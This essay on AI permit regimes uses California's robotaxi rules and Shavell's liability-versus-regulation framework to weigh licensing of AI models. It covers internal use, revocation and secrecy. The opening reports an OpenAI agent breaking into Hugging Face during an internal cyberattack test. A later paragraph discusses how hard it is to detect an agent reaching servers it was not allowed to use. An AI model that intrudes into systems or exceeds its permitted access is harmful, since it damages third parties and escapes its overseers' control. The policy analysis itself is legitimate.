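In July, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and one of the models behind it had not been released. A rule that applied only from the day of release would have come too late. California's robotaxi rules don't have this gap, because companies test their cars on public roads and need a permit from the first mile.

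A lot of AI activity happens inside AI companies. In Larsen and Dean's example, research on stronger models took over three times as much computing power as serving customers. Requiring a permit for public release could increase the risk from internal use. If a company has to wait 60 days for permission to sell a model but can use it internally at once, its staff have 60 more days of exclusive access to its strongest system, which they can use to build the next one without outsiders seeing.

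A permit for internal use would have to apply from the end of training. It could limit how many copies run, which computers they can reach and which of their actions need a person's approval. The waiting periods that companies have proposed are a simple version, since they ban one kind of internal use for a fixed time. More detailed conditions would be harder to enforce. A highway patrol officer can see a robotaxi in a closed lane, but someone would have to work inside an AI company, or read its logs, to notice that an agent had reached a server it wasn't allowed to use. The company might also change its model and its tests every week, and it would be reluctant to share its research with a government that could leak it.

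### Liability and regulation compared

In a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell asked when rules that apply before an accident work better than lawsuits after one. Four things matter:

- **Knowledge.** Liability works better if the companies know more about the risks and benefits than the regulator does.
- **Ability to pay.** Regulation works better if companies could not pay for the harm they might cause.
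- **Chance of a lawsuit.** Regulation works better if companies could escape a lawsuit, for instance because the harm is spread thinly or hard to trace.
- **Administrative cost.** Liability is usually cheaper to run, because courts deal only with cases where harm has happened, while a regulator has to deal with everyone.

For the worst AI risks, regulation has an advantage over lawsuits because few developers could pay for the largest disasters, and victims may be unable to trace the model that harmed them. Knowledge is more evenly balanced, since developers know their models best, but a government may know more about attackers and can learn from one company about a weakness that another has missed. The case for a permit is much weaker for everyday errors by AI agents, because companies have better information about them and can usually pay for the damage.

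In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer that could not pay for the disaster it might cause picks the basic safety regime, at a total cost to society of 2,010 million dollars. A licence that required the comprehensive regime would cut this to 400 million, but it would not stop the firm from releasing a model worth less than that. The firm would bear only 205 million of the cost, so it would still release a model worth 300 million to itself and its customers, and society would lose 100 million.

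To prevent that loss, a regulator would have to refuse permission because the model wasn't useful enough. It would need to know the model's value, which is the information courts lack when they judge activity levels. A scale permit doesn't remove this problem, but it makes it easier to handle because the regulator doesn't have to choose the final number of users at the start. It can first allow a small number that is clearly worth the risk, then decide whether the next increase is worth it.

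Shavell concluded that governments should generally use both liability and regulation, and that meeting the regulator's rules should not excuse a company from paying damages. If it did, companies would do no more than the rules required. Shielding permit holders from lawsuits would also encourage more deployment, because they would no longer include the remaining harm in their prices as they do under strict liability. California's rules fit this view, because a robotaxi company must show that it can pay court judgments before it gets a permit.

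### Objections to permits

Officials may use a permit system arbitrarily when no rules govern how they act. The export controls on Anthropic are a good example, since a restriction aimed at foreigners closed a product to everyone. California's system does have such rules. The DMV must generally give 30 days' notice before it restricts a permit. If it acts at once because of an imminent hazard, the company can demand a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, though the restriction stays in force meanwhile. The DMV must lift a restriction once the company shows it has fixed the problem. A company facing an unwritten federal request has none of these protections.

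Permits can also protect large companies from competition. If a safety case costs $20 million, it adds 2 cents a task for a company that sells a billion tasks and $2 for one that sells 10 million. A limit on numbers also raises prices by creating scarcity, and if the regulator gives permits to existing companies for free, they keep the extra profit. In California, the Assembly committee found that the number of companies testing with a driver had fallen from a high of 58 to 36, while Waymo had driven tens of millions of miles. The rules may have deterred some of the others, but robotaxis are also difficult and expensive to build. A regulator could reduce large companies' advantage by requiring little paperwork for small releases and more evidence as a service grows.

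Regulators are slow to write rules. The DMV opened its draft for comment in April 2025 and adopted the final version a year later. At the rate described earlier, the price of a given AI ability falls about 13-fold in that time, so a rule that named particular models would be out of date before it took effect. Yet the DMV restricted Waymo five days after the second November incident, because it already had the power to do so. An AI law could likewise set reporting duties and regulators' powers in advance, and let regulators change the numerical limits quickly.

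The secrecy of the federal framework is a more serious problem. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Officials have good reason to hide how to bypass a model's safeguards, but not the criteria for delaying a release. Without the criteria, developers can't prepare, courts can't easily tell whether officials treated two companies alike, and outsiders can't check whether a model was released too early. California was not fully open either, since its order took effect on 11 November but became public on the 17th.

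The case for permits also depends on being able to revoke them. The DMV could stop driverless freeway rides because Waymo runs its own cars, and Anthropic could switch off two models because it hosts them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a regulator can no longer reduce the number of copies, so it has to make the right decision before permitting the release.
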